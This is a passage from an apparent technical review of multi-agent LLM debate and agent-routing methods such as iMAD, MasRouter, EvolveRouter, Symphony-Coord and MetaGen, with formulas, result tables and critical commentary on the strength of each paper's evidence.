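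The evidence for mixing different models is weaker than the evidence for using strong ones. A mixed team of three strong models did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano, but replacing two of the copies also changed the team's overall capability, so diversity may not explain the gain. Larger teams also appeared to do better, but Wu and colleagues created the four-agent teams by adding the strongest agent. Changing the debate format did little for a team of only weak models.

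When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed to the correct answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but in one team Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. The ability to resist a mistaken majority would be useful in a critic, but Meta-Debate doesn't test it directly, since a proposal shows only what a model would say at one point in the debate. MADC could make a wrong majority harder to resist by putting its answer where it has the most influence.

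### Choosing how to respond in each round

In MAD, the negative side must begin by disagreeing even if the affirmative side is right. *Analyze–Compose–Execute* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents choose how to act as the debate develops. Its system, ACE, has an observer and two debaters, who explain their answers in numbered points. After each round, the observer compares the debaters' answers and explanations and lists the points on which they agree and differ.

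Each debater then makes two choices. It can adapt its own answer using the other debater's response, revise it independently or retain it. It can also comment on the other debater's answer or withhold comment. This gives six combinations. If the two answers conflict, for example, a debater might revise its own independently and criticise the other. The debaters carry out their choices, and the cycle repeats until the observer decides the discussion can stop.

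In one example, two debaters must choose a humorous edit of the film title "rain man". One first answers "rains man" and the other "rain men". In the second round, one of them switches to "ruin man", the correct option. The other agrees in the third round, and the observer ends the discussion. A vote between the opening answers could not have solved the question, because both were wrong.

On the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, ACE averaged 61.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the best of four fixed debate formats averaged 52.5%. ACE had the highest score on 17 tasks. Gu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of acts mattered by replacing it with a random one:

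| Task | ACE | ACE with random acts | Best fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.1% | 21.6% | 27.3% |
| Date understanding | 71.0% | 47.0% | 53.2% |
| Penguins in a table | 70.1% | 49.7% | 60.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 32.9% | 17.3% | 28.1% |

On every task, choosing acts at random did worse than the best fixed format, so flexibility helped only when the agents chose sensibly. ACE's largest advantage, 65.9% against 36.2%, came on multi-step arithmetic, where writing explanations as separate points may itself help a model. Testing a version with the same numbered explanations but one fixed act would show how much of the gain comes from choosing acts.

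Instructions about conduct may also change how agents talk more than what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested teams of recent models, including three GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B, on 50 opinion questions. Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies with friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% with hostile ones. Yet in every team, agents' first and last choices were the same in more than 92% of cases.

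Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the agents may have had no good reason to change their minds. The result is still relevant to Meta-Debate, whose reviewers reward a candidate for the negative side if it disagrees. A model can perform that role well in writing without becoming more likely to correct a mistake.

### Deciding whether to debate

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version of Meta-Debate could skip questions that are too easy or too hard for the assignment of models to roles to matter. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) applied the same idea to the debate itself in *iMAD*. They counted how often a debate in the MAD format corrected a single agent's wrong answer and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

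| Benchmark | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer spoiled | Tokens per question, single agent | Tokens per question, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 11.9% | 6.6% | 653 | 4,034 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 6.9% | 4.2% | 764 | 3,348 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.1% | 14.0% | 618 | 3,446 |

On GSM8K, debate raised accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4% by correcting 19.1% of the answers and spoiling 14.0%. A system that debated only when this would correct an answer would score 90.4%, though some of the changes are probably due to chance, and no system could predict those. As with choosing between two roles, a system beats the better option, here debating every time, only if it picks the right method on more than about 58% (19.1/33.1) of the questions where exactly one method is right. A less accurate system could still be worthwhile for the tokens it saves.

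The simplest rule is to debate when the model reports low confidence. DOWN, another 2025 method, does this, but Fan and colleagues object that it needs labelled questions from the test data to set the confidence threshold. They also found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

iMAD asks a single agent to answer the question, argue for a plausible alternative answer and state its confidence in both. A program extracts 41 features from the response, such as hedging words, readability and the type of question. A small neural network turns these features and the confidence score into a number between 0 and 1, and the system starts a debate if the number falls below a threshold. On six datasets that the network had not seen in training, iMAD used up to 92% fewer tokens than competing methods and was up to 13.5% more accurate.

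These are the best cases. The training labels also don't quite match the decision, because they record whether the single agent's answer was right rather than whether a debate would have repaired it. Fan and colleagues designed the training objective to steer the network towards repairable errors, but no training examples are labelled as repairable.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), which classifies how the parts of an argument relate to one another, provides a clear case against debating everything. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse, so it gained little overall. The researchers then restricted debate to the 14% of cases where the agent making the initial prediction was least certain. When that agent's confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved 54 predictions and made 41 worse. When the margin was above 0.8, 62% of the 49 changes were for the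 worse. It makes sense that debate would help more when the agent is less certain, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 54 to 41 would occur about 22% of the time.

The right threshold may also change with the questions a system receives. *CascadeDebate* (2026) moves from smaller to larger models, holds a debate at each level only when it seems necessary, and passes unresolved questions to a human expert. Adjusting the thresholds during use raised accuracy by 21–52% in relative terms over fixed policies.

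## Learned routers that pick agents from a pool

Meta-Debate needs 18 calls per question to fill three roles from three models, because every candidate drafts and reviews proposals. A learned router instead uses the question to select from an agent pool, a stored set of models, role prompts or pairs of the two, before any agent has answered. It learns from the results of earlier selections, so most of the computation happens during training. This training usually requires questions with known answers, which Zhang and colleagues did not need for Meta-Debate.

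A fixed pool lets designers test every agent beforehand, check its output format and keep a record of its results. But the router can only choose roles already stored in the pool, whereas MetaGen can write a new role and cache it for later. Like a set of role prompts, a pool is useful only if its members get different questions right.

### DyLAN's importance score

DyLAN (Dynamic LLM-Agent Network), published in 2024, was an early system for choosing a team from a larger set of candidates. It first runs the candidates together on a task. They answer in rounds, and each agent rates the answers it reads from the round before. DyLAN then works backwards from the last round to calculate how much each agent contributed. If agent i has importance I(t, i) in round t and gave agent j's previous answer the rating w(j, i), then

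I(t − 1, j) = Σ I(t, i) · w(j, i), summed over the agents i that read j's answer

Suppose two agents in the last round each have an importance of 0.5. They rate a solver's earlier answer 0.8 and 0.6, and a critic's 0.2 and 0.4. The solver scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and the critic scores 0.3. DyLAN adds up each agent's scores over all rounds and keeps the highest scorers.

The calculation doesn't need known correct answers, but like Meta-Debate's reviews, it can give a high score to an agent that is persuasive but wrong. Later routers mostly learn from whether the answer was right.

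### MasRouter: the mode, then the roles, then the models

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MasRouter*, trained a router to design the whole team for each question. Its pool contains 26 roles and four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. It also has six collaboration modes, including self-consistency, debate and a chain. A team can have up to six agents. With 104 pairs of role and model for each place, there are more than a trillion ways to fill a team of six, so the router divides the decision into stages:

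1. It chooses a collaboration mode from the question.
2. It estimates the question's difficulty and sets the number of agents, k.
3. It chooses the roles one at a time, taking into account the mode and the roles already chosen.
4. It chooses the models, given the question, the mode and all the roles.

In the paper's example, the question is how fast an electric motor can lift a 6 kg mass. The router selects a chain in which a physicist supplies the formula, a mathematician does the calculation, a programmer turns it into code and a test engineer checks the code.

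At each stage, a text encoder turns the question and the options into vectors. An option's probability is proportional to exp(v · h / τ), where v is the option's vector, h summarises the question and the choices so far, and τ controls how strongly the router favours the best match. A team's probability is the product of the probabilities of the options chosen at each stage.

The last stage is less specific than the example suggests. In Yue and colleagues' equation, the router draws all the team's models from one distribution that depends on the full set of roles. The router therefore chooses a mix of models to suit the team, but it doesn't directly assign the model that is best at mathematics to the mathematician, for example.

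Training minimises

E[−p(a | Q) + λ · C(S; Q)]

where p(a | Q) is the probability of producing the correct answer a, C is the cost of running the team and λ sets how much cost matters. The experiments used values of λ from 5 to 25. If the cost is in dollars, λ = 15 means that an extra agent costing a tenth of a cent has to raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.5 percentage points.

Because the router samples discrete options, ordinary gradient descent cannot pass through its choices. Yue and colleagues use policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. In its simplest form, the router samples a team, runs it, calculates the reward R (correctness minus λ times the cost) and updates its parameters θ:

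θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log P(S | Q)

Here η is the learning rate. Choices that led to a high reward become more likely for similar questions.

| Method | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 80.54% | 80.04% | 92.67% | 74.39% | 82.61% | 73.00% |
| RouterDC, which picks one model per question | 82.42% | 82.01% | 93.68% | 73.46% | 87.75% | 75.20% |
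| AFlow with GPT-4o-mini | 84.20% | 83.10% | 92.30% | 73.35% | 90.06% | 82.20% |
| MasRouter | 85.93% | 84.25% | 95.45% | 75.42% | 90.62% | 84.00% |

MasRouter had the highest score on all five benchmarks, but it beat the best alternative on each by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. On MATH, self-consistency with Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 75.31%, less than one question out of 519 behind MasRouter. No single alternative came that close on all five benchmarks, so MasRouter's average is more impressive than its lead on any one of them.

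The savings are larger. Yue and colleagues report that MasRouter cut the cost of running HumanEval by 49%, from $0.363 to $0.185 (the figure in the abstract is "up to 52.07%"). On MBPP, it cost 40–44% less to run than AFlow. When they used it only to choose the models in an existing debate system, the cost of running MMLU fell from $25.56 with GPT-4o-mini to $19.39, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.2%.

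They also replaced each stage with a random choice to see how much it contributed:

| Version | GSM8K | Cost | MATH | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MasRouter | 95.45% | $1.59 | 75.42% | $3.58 |
| Random mode | 93.84% | $2.38 | 72.77% | $4.48 |
| Random roles | 94.70% | $1.67 | 73.01% | $3.63 |
| Random models | 93.36% | $1.98 | 71.08% | $4.16 |
| No cost term in training | 95.63% | $2.45 | 75.18% | $5.07 |

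Accuracy fell most when the models were chosen at random and least when the roles were. This fits the evidence that the best role prompt for a question is hard to predict, although choosing roles at random still lost 2.4 points on MATH, which suggests that the choice of roles had some value. The cost term reduced spending by about 35% on GSM8K and 29% on MATH with almost no effect on accuracy.

### EvolveRouter: training the router and repairing the agents

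MasRouter does not revise its role prompts, even when they work badly. *EvolveRouter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a router and rewriting the prompts of agents that the router's results show to be weak. Its pool of 24 agents combines four models with six ways of answering, such as chain of thought, self-consistency and debate. The four models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and gpt-oss-20b, are small or older.

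All 24 agents first answer every training question. Each answer receives an F1 score between 0 and 1 for how far its words overlap with the correct answer. These scores determine how much weight the router should give each agent:

p*(a | q) = exp(F1ₐ(q)/τ) / Σ exp(F1ₐ′(q)/τ), summed over all agents a′

With τ = 0.25, the value in the experiments, three agents that score 1, 0.5 and 0 would get target weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The router's own weights p(a | q) come from a neural network that works on a graph of the question, the agents and the people, places and things in the accompanying text. Training minimises the difference between the two sets of weights:

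L(q) = Σ p*(a | q) · log[p*(a | q) / p(a | q)]

The next step is to decide which prompts to rewrite. A role qualifies only if it does badly on several models, since a failure on one model may not be the prompt's fault. EvolveRouter then ranks the agents by

priority(a) = (1 − average F1) × (0.3 + average router weight)

An agent with an F1 of 0.45 and a weight of 0.02 has a priority of 0.176. One with an F1 of 0.50 and a weight of 0.10 has a priority of 0.200, so its prompt comes first for repair even though that agent is more accurate. The reasoning is that repairing the prompt of an agent the router rarely uses would change few final answers.

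EvolveRouter gives GPT-4o-mini an agent's prompt and examples of the agent's failures, and GPT-4o-mini writes three alternatives that each add, reword or remove only a few sentences. EvolveRouter tests these on validation questions and keeps the best one unless it clearly hurts performance. It then continues training the existing router with the new prompts, and undoes the update if the validation score falls by more than 0.03. Two or three rounds are usually enough.

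For a new question, EvolveRouter calls the agents in order of their weights until enough of them agree. The agreement score is the combined weight of the agents that gave the leading answer, divided by the weight of all the agents called so far. If agents with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 answer X, X and Y, the score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Stopping early reduced the number of agents called from 24 to an average of 2.9–7.4, depending on the benchmark. Some agents use more computation than others, however, since self-consistency samples several answers.

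The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The last column shows what a perfect choice of agent for each question would have achieved.

| Benchmark | Best single agent | Router, original prompts | Router, rewritten prompts | Best agent in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 91.8 |
| HotpotQA | 68.7 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 87.8 |
| NewsQA | 62.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 80.5 |
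| TriviaQA | 60.3 | 63.1 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| NGQA (nutrition) | 48.4 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 69.3 |

With the original prompts, routing beat the best single agent by 1.0 to 2.8 points, or 6–23% of the possible improvement. As with personas, part of the hindsight score comes from having many attempts at each question, so no router could reach it. Each test set also had only 100 questions, so gains of one or two points are uncertain.

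Rewriting the prompts helped more than routing on three of the five benchmarks, and by far the most on TriviaQA. The accepted changes included telling agents to give their best guess instead of declining to answer, and adding formatting rules. Both could raise F1 without improving an agent's reasoning. The choice of prompts to rewrite still mattered, since always rewriting the weakest agent's prompt lowered the TriviaQA score from 62.8 to 59.5.

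On 2WikiMultihopQA, all six gpt-oss-20b agents individually scored between 71.7 and 75.2, while the six Qwen2.5-7B agents scored between 46.3 and 51.0. On NGQA, gpt-oss-20b was the weakest model, scoring 33.7–35.7, and Llama-3-8B scored 45.6–48.4. A router could therefore do fairly well by learning which model suits each benchmark, without distinguishing between questions. This agrees with MasRouter's results, in which the choice of model mattered more than the choice of role.

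### Symphony-Coord: learning while in use

Symphony-Coord, discussed earlier for its role prompts and division of labour, can continue learning after training. It treats the choice of agent as a contextual bandit problem, in which the router receives some information about each agent, picks one and gets feedback only on that one's performance. The router must balance using agents that have done well against trying those it has less data on.

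For each subtask, the router first makes a shortlist of three agents. It scores them on how closely their stated capabilities match the wording of the subtask, on past success and on recent reliability. It then describes each shortlisted agent j by a vector xⱼ of six numbers: a constant, the same match score, current load, response time, reputation and availability. The agent with the highest value of

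xⱼᵀθ + β√(xⱼᵀA⁻¹xⱼ)

gets the subtask. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for combinations of features that the router has rarely tried, and β controls its size. When the reward r for the chosen agent arrives, the router updates

A ← A + xxᵀ, b ← b + rx, θ ← A⁻¹b

This method is called LinUCB. Suppose the router uses only one feature, the match score, and starts with A = 1 and b = 0. If it picks an agent with a match score of 0.8 and receives a reward of 1, A becomes 1.64, b becomes 0.8 and θ becomes about 0.49. The expected reward for that agent rises from 0 to 0.39, and its uncertainty bonus falls from 0.8β to 0.62β.

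All the agents share the same θ, so the router does not learn separately that one agent is good at geometry and another at algebra. Only one of the six features, the match score, depends on the subtask's content. The router can learn how much weight to give that score and features such as reputation and speed, but it has no direct way to discover a skill missing from an agent's description.

The reward depends on whether the output is valid, agreement with the final vote, speed and, when the correct answer is available, correctness. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding agreement can reinforce mistakes that agents share, so they limit the size of the agreement reward and stop all updates during the final test.

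The component tests used 100 medical exam questions, after 500 questions for startup and training. The full system's score is the one reported for DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 51% |
| Random choice of agent | 52% |
| LinUCB alone | 73% |
| Shortlist alone, always using its top agent | 74% |
| Shortlist and division into subtasks | 77% |
| Shortlist and LinUCB | 79% |
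| Shortlist, subtasks and LinUCB | 86% |

LinUCB did much better than choosing at random, but no better than always taking the top agent on the shortlist. Its contribution to the full system was nine questions out of 100. The comparison lacks a version that always uses the agent that did best in training.

Symphony-Coord had a better average than the other multi-agent systems on three models, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, although it lost some individual comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 77% on GSM8K, compared with 58% for the model answering directly. However, the same model scored 93.1% with plain chain of thought in the MetaGen experiments. The test questions and settings differed, but a gap this large suggests that something in Symphony-Coord's set-up lowered the scores, so its gains are hard to generalise.

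The evidence for continued learning is clearer. Guan and colleagues gave the system medical questions, then GSM8K, then more medical questions. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 69% on the first 100 questions to 77% on the last 100, while a copy of the router that had stopped learning fell from 69% to 65%. In a simulation based on recorded response times and errors, they made a previously strong agent unreliable. The share of successful calls fell from 89% to 84% with learning and from 90% to 17% without it. The simulation measured whether calls succeeded, not whether the answers were correct.

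### Learning the roles inside the models

MLC (Multi-LLM Cooperation), the method in *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains the debating models themselves, whereas the routers above choose between agents whose underlying models stay the same. Three models debate a mathematics question, each starting with a slightly different instruction, such as to stick to its own view or to treat the others' answers as advice. A network turns these instructions into role embeddings, which are vectors that influence each model's responses and change during training.

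Each response earns a reward based on how similar its text is to the correct answer, which is a weak signal because a wrong solution can resemble a right one. From these rewards, MLC estimates a value Qᵢ for each model's behaviour, and a mixing network combines the estimates into a value for the team, Q_tot. The network satisfies

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

so an improvement in one model's estimated value can never lower the team's. Since nothing so far would stop the models from all learning the same behaviour, MLC also represents each one by a probability distribution Nᵢ, from which it samples a vector zᵢ. It measures how much two models differ by

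D(i, j) = α · KL(Nᵢ ‖ Nⱼ) − β · MI(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term grows as the distributions move apart, and the second subtracts the information that the two vectors share. The aim is to make D large, but the printed formula adds D to a loss that training minimises, which would make the models more alike unless D's weight is negative.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), MLC averaged 84.5% across seven mathematics datasets, compared with 80.3% for ordinary debate and 77.6% for the model alone. Removing any one of three components eliminated most or all of the gain over debate. The average fell to 80.4% without the differentiation term, 80.3% without the role prompts, and 80.9% without the mixing network. The paper's largest reported gain, 18.33 points for Mistral-7B, applies only to GSM8K. Across all seven datasets, Mistral gained 3.8 points over debate.

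Unlike the ordinary debate, MLC trains its models, so training alone might explain some of the gain. Fine-tuning a single model on the same questions would be a useful comparison. MLC also learns roles for a kind of task rather than choosing new ones for each question.

*Mixture of Debaters* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the team with a single model that processes images and text. It freezes the model and adds small trainable adapters. A standard adapter changes a layer's output by BAx, where matrix A compresses the input x to a few numbers and matrix B expands them again. Mixture of Debaters divides A and B into eight pieces each, called experts. One router selects four pieces of A and another selects four of B. A selected pair with router weights g_A and g_B has a combined weight of √(g_A · g_B).

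The routers choose an expert for every token, so the model could switch experts in the middle of an argument. The routers therefore base each choice on the average of the last 16 tokens. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, this averaging cut the share of neighbouring tokens with different top experts from 71% to 39% and raised accuracy from 35.2% to 37.9%.

The researchers collect correct and incorrect answers from the model, put some of them in the prompt and train the model to answer correctly. Some examples require it to change a mistaken view, and others require it to keep a correct one despite misleading answers. Training LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an early 2024 model, on consistently correct answers alone raised its accuracy on MMMU from 35.0% to 36.6%, and training it on all the examples raised accuracy to 37.9%. More than half the gain therefore came from ordinary practice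 on correct answers. A second round, in which the model reconsiders, raised accuracy to 38.4%, compared with 36.2% for a conventional debate.

The method used 87% fewer tokens than the conventional debate and was 3.7 times as fast. But on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 2025 model, MMMU accuracy fell from 53.1% for the unmodified model to 49.5% after two rounds. It's also doubtful that the experts are debaters. Liang and colleagues describe one router as assigning roles and the other as managing the debate, but nothing in the training assigns the routers those jobs. The patterns they found mostly followed subject, with some experts more active on science and others on history.

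### Where routers break

A router needs enough examples to tell its agents apart. EvolveRouter runs all 24 agents on every training question, which takes 12,000 agent calls for 500 questions. A system that runs only the agent it selects collects much less data from the same questions. If it divides 500 questions evenly among 20 agents, each agent answers 25, and the measured accuracy of an agent that is right half the time has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two such agents to 2.5 points would take about 800 questions each, and learning which agent is best at each type of question would take more.

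Large pools also make the selector's task harder. When Symphony-Coord chose from a shortlist of three agents in a pool of 20, the shortlist included the best agent for 81% of decisions and the system's accuracy was 86%. With a shortlist of 30 from a pool of 100, the best agent was included 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76%, so having the best agent available was clearly not enough. The experiment changed both sizes at once, so the effect of pool size can't be separated from that of shortlist size.

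What a router learns may not apply to other questions. Huang and colleagues took a router developed on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and used it on other benchmarks with the agents' original prompts:

| Benchmark | Router developed on that benchmark | Router from HotpotQA | Random choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 77.7 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
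| NewsQA | 64.7 | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| NGQA | 54.0 | 38.4 | 47.4 |

On two of the three datasets, the transferred router did worse than choosing at random. Even on 2WikiMultihopQA, which also requires combining facts from Wikipedia, it kept almost none of its advantage. Part of the loss comes from transferring the router without its rewritten prompts. Transferring both raised the scores to 57.4, 59.9 and 45.1, but the NGQA score was still below that of random choice.

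New models cause a similar problem, because the router has no record of how they perform. MasRouter uses a written description of a new model to place it among the existing ones. When Yue and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 to the pool, the router chose it 12% of the time on MMLU and 27% on MATH, and MMLU accuracy rose from 84.25% to 85.40%. This shows that the router can use a new model without extensive retraining, but not whether it used the model well. The main comparison leaves out DeepSeek-V3 on its own, and always choosing that stronger model might have done better. A description can also be wrong. Yue and colleagues assume that every model in the pool is good and warn that a compromised one could mislead the others.

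A router cannot produce a correct answer if every agent in the pool fails. Even with a perfect choice among EvolveRouter's 24 agents, the answer exactly matched the correct one on only 60.7% of TriviaQA questions and 27.0% of NGQA questions. On the other questions, some answers were partly right or differed only in wording, but no agent's answer matched exactly. Questions that all the agents get equally wrong also give the router no information about which agent to prefer, because the agents' target weights are equal.

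A high agreement score can also come from a shared mistake. If the first three agents all answer 3 to the rolling circle problem, EvolveRouter's agreement score is 1, the highest possible, and the system can stop before it reaches an agent that would have given the correct answer, 4.

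## Generating new roles for each question

Some systems use a language model to write new roles for each question, which avoids the limits of a fixed pool. For the rolling circle problem, the model might write a "path tracer" role with a prompt to follow the centre of circle A before counting the turns.

The drawback of generating a new role for each question is that the role has no track record, so the system can judge it only by its wording or by what happens when the team runs.

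### How MetaGen writes a role

MetaGen, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, writes and revises roles without training any model. It stores each role as a record with five parts:

r = (N, D, S, U, C)

For the rolling circle problem, a record might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Name | Path tracer |
| D | Description | Works out how far the centre of a moving shape travels |
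| S | System prompt template | "Describe the path of the centre before you calculate anything" |
| U | User prompt template | A message with gaps for the question and other agents' output |
| C | Capabilities or tools | Python interpreter |

An agent called the Architect reads the question and drafts three candidate roles. A filter then removes any candidate whose prompt lacks a required element, such as the placeholder for the question, or contains a restricted keyword. The filter catches prompts that would break the program but can't detect prompts that give bad advice.

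MetaGen next checks whether each remaining candidate is new. A small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the role descriptions into vectors, and the system measures the distances between them. Candidate c receives the score

S(c) = λ · min d(c, r) + (1 − λ) · min d(c, r′)

The first minimum is the distance from c to the nearest stored role r, and the second is the distance to the nearest other candidate r′. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. MetaGen keeps the highest-scoring candidates above a threshold δ. Wang and colleagues don't give the values of λ and δ, so suppose that both are 0.5:

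| Candidate | Nearest stored role | Nearest other candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Rotation counter | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Answer formatter | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

Only the answer formatter passes. The two geometry roles both score badly because they resemble each other, although dropping one would have removed the duplication. The formula scores a role higher when it differs from the others, and a role can differ because it has little to do with the question.

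The score helps keep the library small. If a question resembles earlier ones, the Architect's candidates will probably resemble roles already in the library and score low. MetaGen then uses the stored roles instead of adding near copies.

### Building and revising the team

MetaGen builds each team around a short fixed chain. Wang and colleagues specify this chain only for programming, where a hub passes the request to a programmer, whose code goes to an evaluator.

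The system then ranks the stored and new roles together. Each role r has a list of features φ(r), including its relevance to the question, its capabilities and any past results, and its priority is the weighted sum

s(r) = w · φ(r)

MetaGen adds two roles to the chain, usually those with the highest priority, but with a probability of 0.15 it chooses at random. It can therefore choose an older role over one that the Architect has just written. MetaGen scores the possible links between agents in a similar way and adds those above a threshold, unless they would create a loop.

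The team then works on the question. If its output passes the checks, MetaGen returns the answer. Otherwise it makes up to two kinds of change and runs the team again:

- **Prompts.** It picks a role whose messages have been repetitive, unstable or too long, and rewrites that role's prompt using the error messages or failed checks.
- **Links.** It switches off or swaps one link that the team can do without, while keeping at least one path to the agent that gives the final answer.

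Suppose a program crashes when its input is an empty list. MetaGen could prompt a testing role to start with unusual inputs. It could also remove the link from a planner that keeps sending that role the same notes.

For programming tasks, the evaluator can run tests to decide whether an attempt has passed. For other tasks, Wang and colleagues mention format and self-consistency checks, but they don't specify what counts as a pass in mathematics, general knowledge or language questions.

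The MetaGen paper doesn't state which tests the evaluator runs on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. If they are the benchmark's own tests, MetaGen can keep trying until it passes them, which gives it an advantage over methods that get only one attempt.

### The reward and the role cache

After each question, MetaGen calculates a reward from the result and the cost:

R = pass − 0.001 · C

Here pass is 1 or 0, and C is what the paper calls "total token usage". The system then updates the weights it uses to rank roles and links:

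w ← w + 0.15 · R · f

where f is the list of features of a role or link that the team used. A positive reward makes similar choices more likely on later questions.

The paper doesn't say whether C counts single tokens or thousands of tokens. In one of the experiments, MetaGen used about 2,500 tokens per question, which gives very different rewards:

| Unit of C | Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure |
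|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Thousands of tokens | 1 − 0.0025 = 0.9975 | −0.0025 |

For a role whose relevance feature is 0.8, a pass raises the weight on relevance by about 0.12 if C is in thousands of tokens, but lowers it by 0.18 if C is in tokens. With C in tokens, every run longer than 1,000 tokens trains the system to avoid what it just did, even if the answer passed.

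Wang and colleagues intend successful runs that use few tokens to receive positive updates, so they probably scaled the token count in some way. But if they counted in thousands, token use would hardly matter. A run would need a million tokens to cancel the reward for a pass, and a failure would barely change the weights. Anyone who wants to reproduce MetaGen would first have to settle how the count was scaled.

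The whole team also shares one reward, so an added role that contributes nothing receives the same R as one that solves the problem. On a benchmark where more than 90% of runs succeed, a useless role will usually be rewarded.

If the run passes, MetaGen saves a few of its most effective new or rewritten roles in a role cache and treats them as high-priority candidates for later questions. A path tracer that helped with one rolling-circle question could then join the team for the next one without the Architect writing it again. MetaGen also saves roles from runs whose wrong answers pass the checks.

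### Results on DeepSeek-V3

Wang and colleagues ran every method on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and in MNLI the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | AQuA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought with worked examples | 95.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
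| Self-consistency, ten samples | 93.9% | 84.1% | 92.2% | 77.2% | 84.0% |
| Fixed team, all agents linked | 94.6% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
| G-Designer, which designs the links | 96.3% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 89.0% | – |
| MetaGen | 96.4% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% |

The paper reports an average lead of 1.8 points over G-Designer, but this compares MetaGen's average on five datasets with G-Designer's on four. On the four datasets they share, the lead is 1.9 points. Nearly all of it comes from AQuA, where MetaGen is 6.7 points ahead. The two systems tie on MMLU and differ by only one or two of the 164 problems on HumanEval.

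A single agent with worked examples averaged 89.9% across the five datasets, more than any of the fixed teams. MetaGen beat the single agent by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, but by 11.1 on AQuA and 9.4 on MNLI.

To find out which parts of MetaGen mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | HumanEval | Loss | MMLU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaGen | 95.1% | – | 93.5% | – |
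| No role generation | 92.1% | 3.0 | 91.1% | 2.4 |
| No learned choice of roles and links | 93.9% | 1.2 | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| No changes during a question | 92.7% | 2.4 | 91.7% | 1.8 |
| No memory between questions | 92.7% | 2.4 | 92.6% | 0.9 |

Removing role generation hurt performance the most. With a fixed set of roles, MetaGen did no better than the single agent with worked examples, which scored 92.1% on HumanEval and 91.5% on MMLU. This is the paper's best evidence that writing new roles helps.

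The evidence is still thin. On HumanEval, the loss of 3.0 points is five problems, one more than the loss from removing either memory or changes during a question. The test also leaves out AQuA and MNLI, the datasets where MetaGen gained most, so it can't explain those gains. It also doesn't show that the content of the new roles matters. A useful control would replace each generated role with a general-purpose assistant, keeping the number of agents the same.

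The version without changes during a question has a similar problem, because it also removes the retries. Rerunning the same team with the same prompts after a failed check would show how much of the 2.4 points comes from retrying.

Another experiment tested whether MetaGen adapts when the type of question changes. The system answered 50 questions from MMLU, then 50 from MNLI, then 50 from HumanEval. MetaGen scored 92.7% overall, which is four more correct answers out of 150 than a version with frozen roles and links (90.0%). A version that changed its links at random scored 90.7%.

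The scores for the three parts don't match these totals. MetaGen's 94%, 88% and 100% add up to 141 correct answers (94.0%), and the frozen version's 92%, 80% and 94% add up to 133 (88.7%), which makes the lead eight questions. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and chance could plausibly account for either lead. The claim that MetaGen recovers quickly after a change rests on a 10-point advantage over the frozen version on the first 20 MNLI questions, a difference of two answers.

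The token counts come from a different model, GPT-4. MetaGen used 1.2 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for G-Designer (including training) and 9.8 million for the fully linked team. The paper doesn't identify the questions used for these totals, so readers can't compare the difference in token use with the accuracy results.

### EvoAgent: adding experts to a draft answer

MetaGen's Architect writes its first roles before any agent has tried the question. *EVOAGENT* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from one existing agent's answer and creates experts to improve it. Yuan and colleagues first released the method in June 2024.

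1. The existing agent answers the question.
2. A language model reads the question, the answer and the descriptions of any experts it has already created, then describes a new one.
3. The model checks whether the new expert is worth keeping.
4. The expert gives its own answer.
5. The model uses that answer to revise the previous one. The prompt warns that the expert may be wrong.

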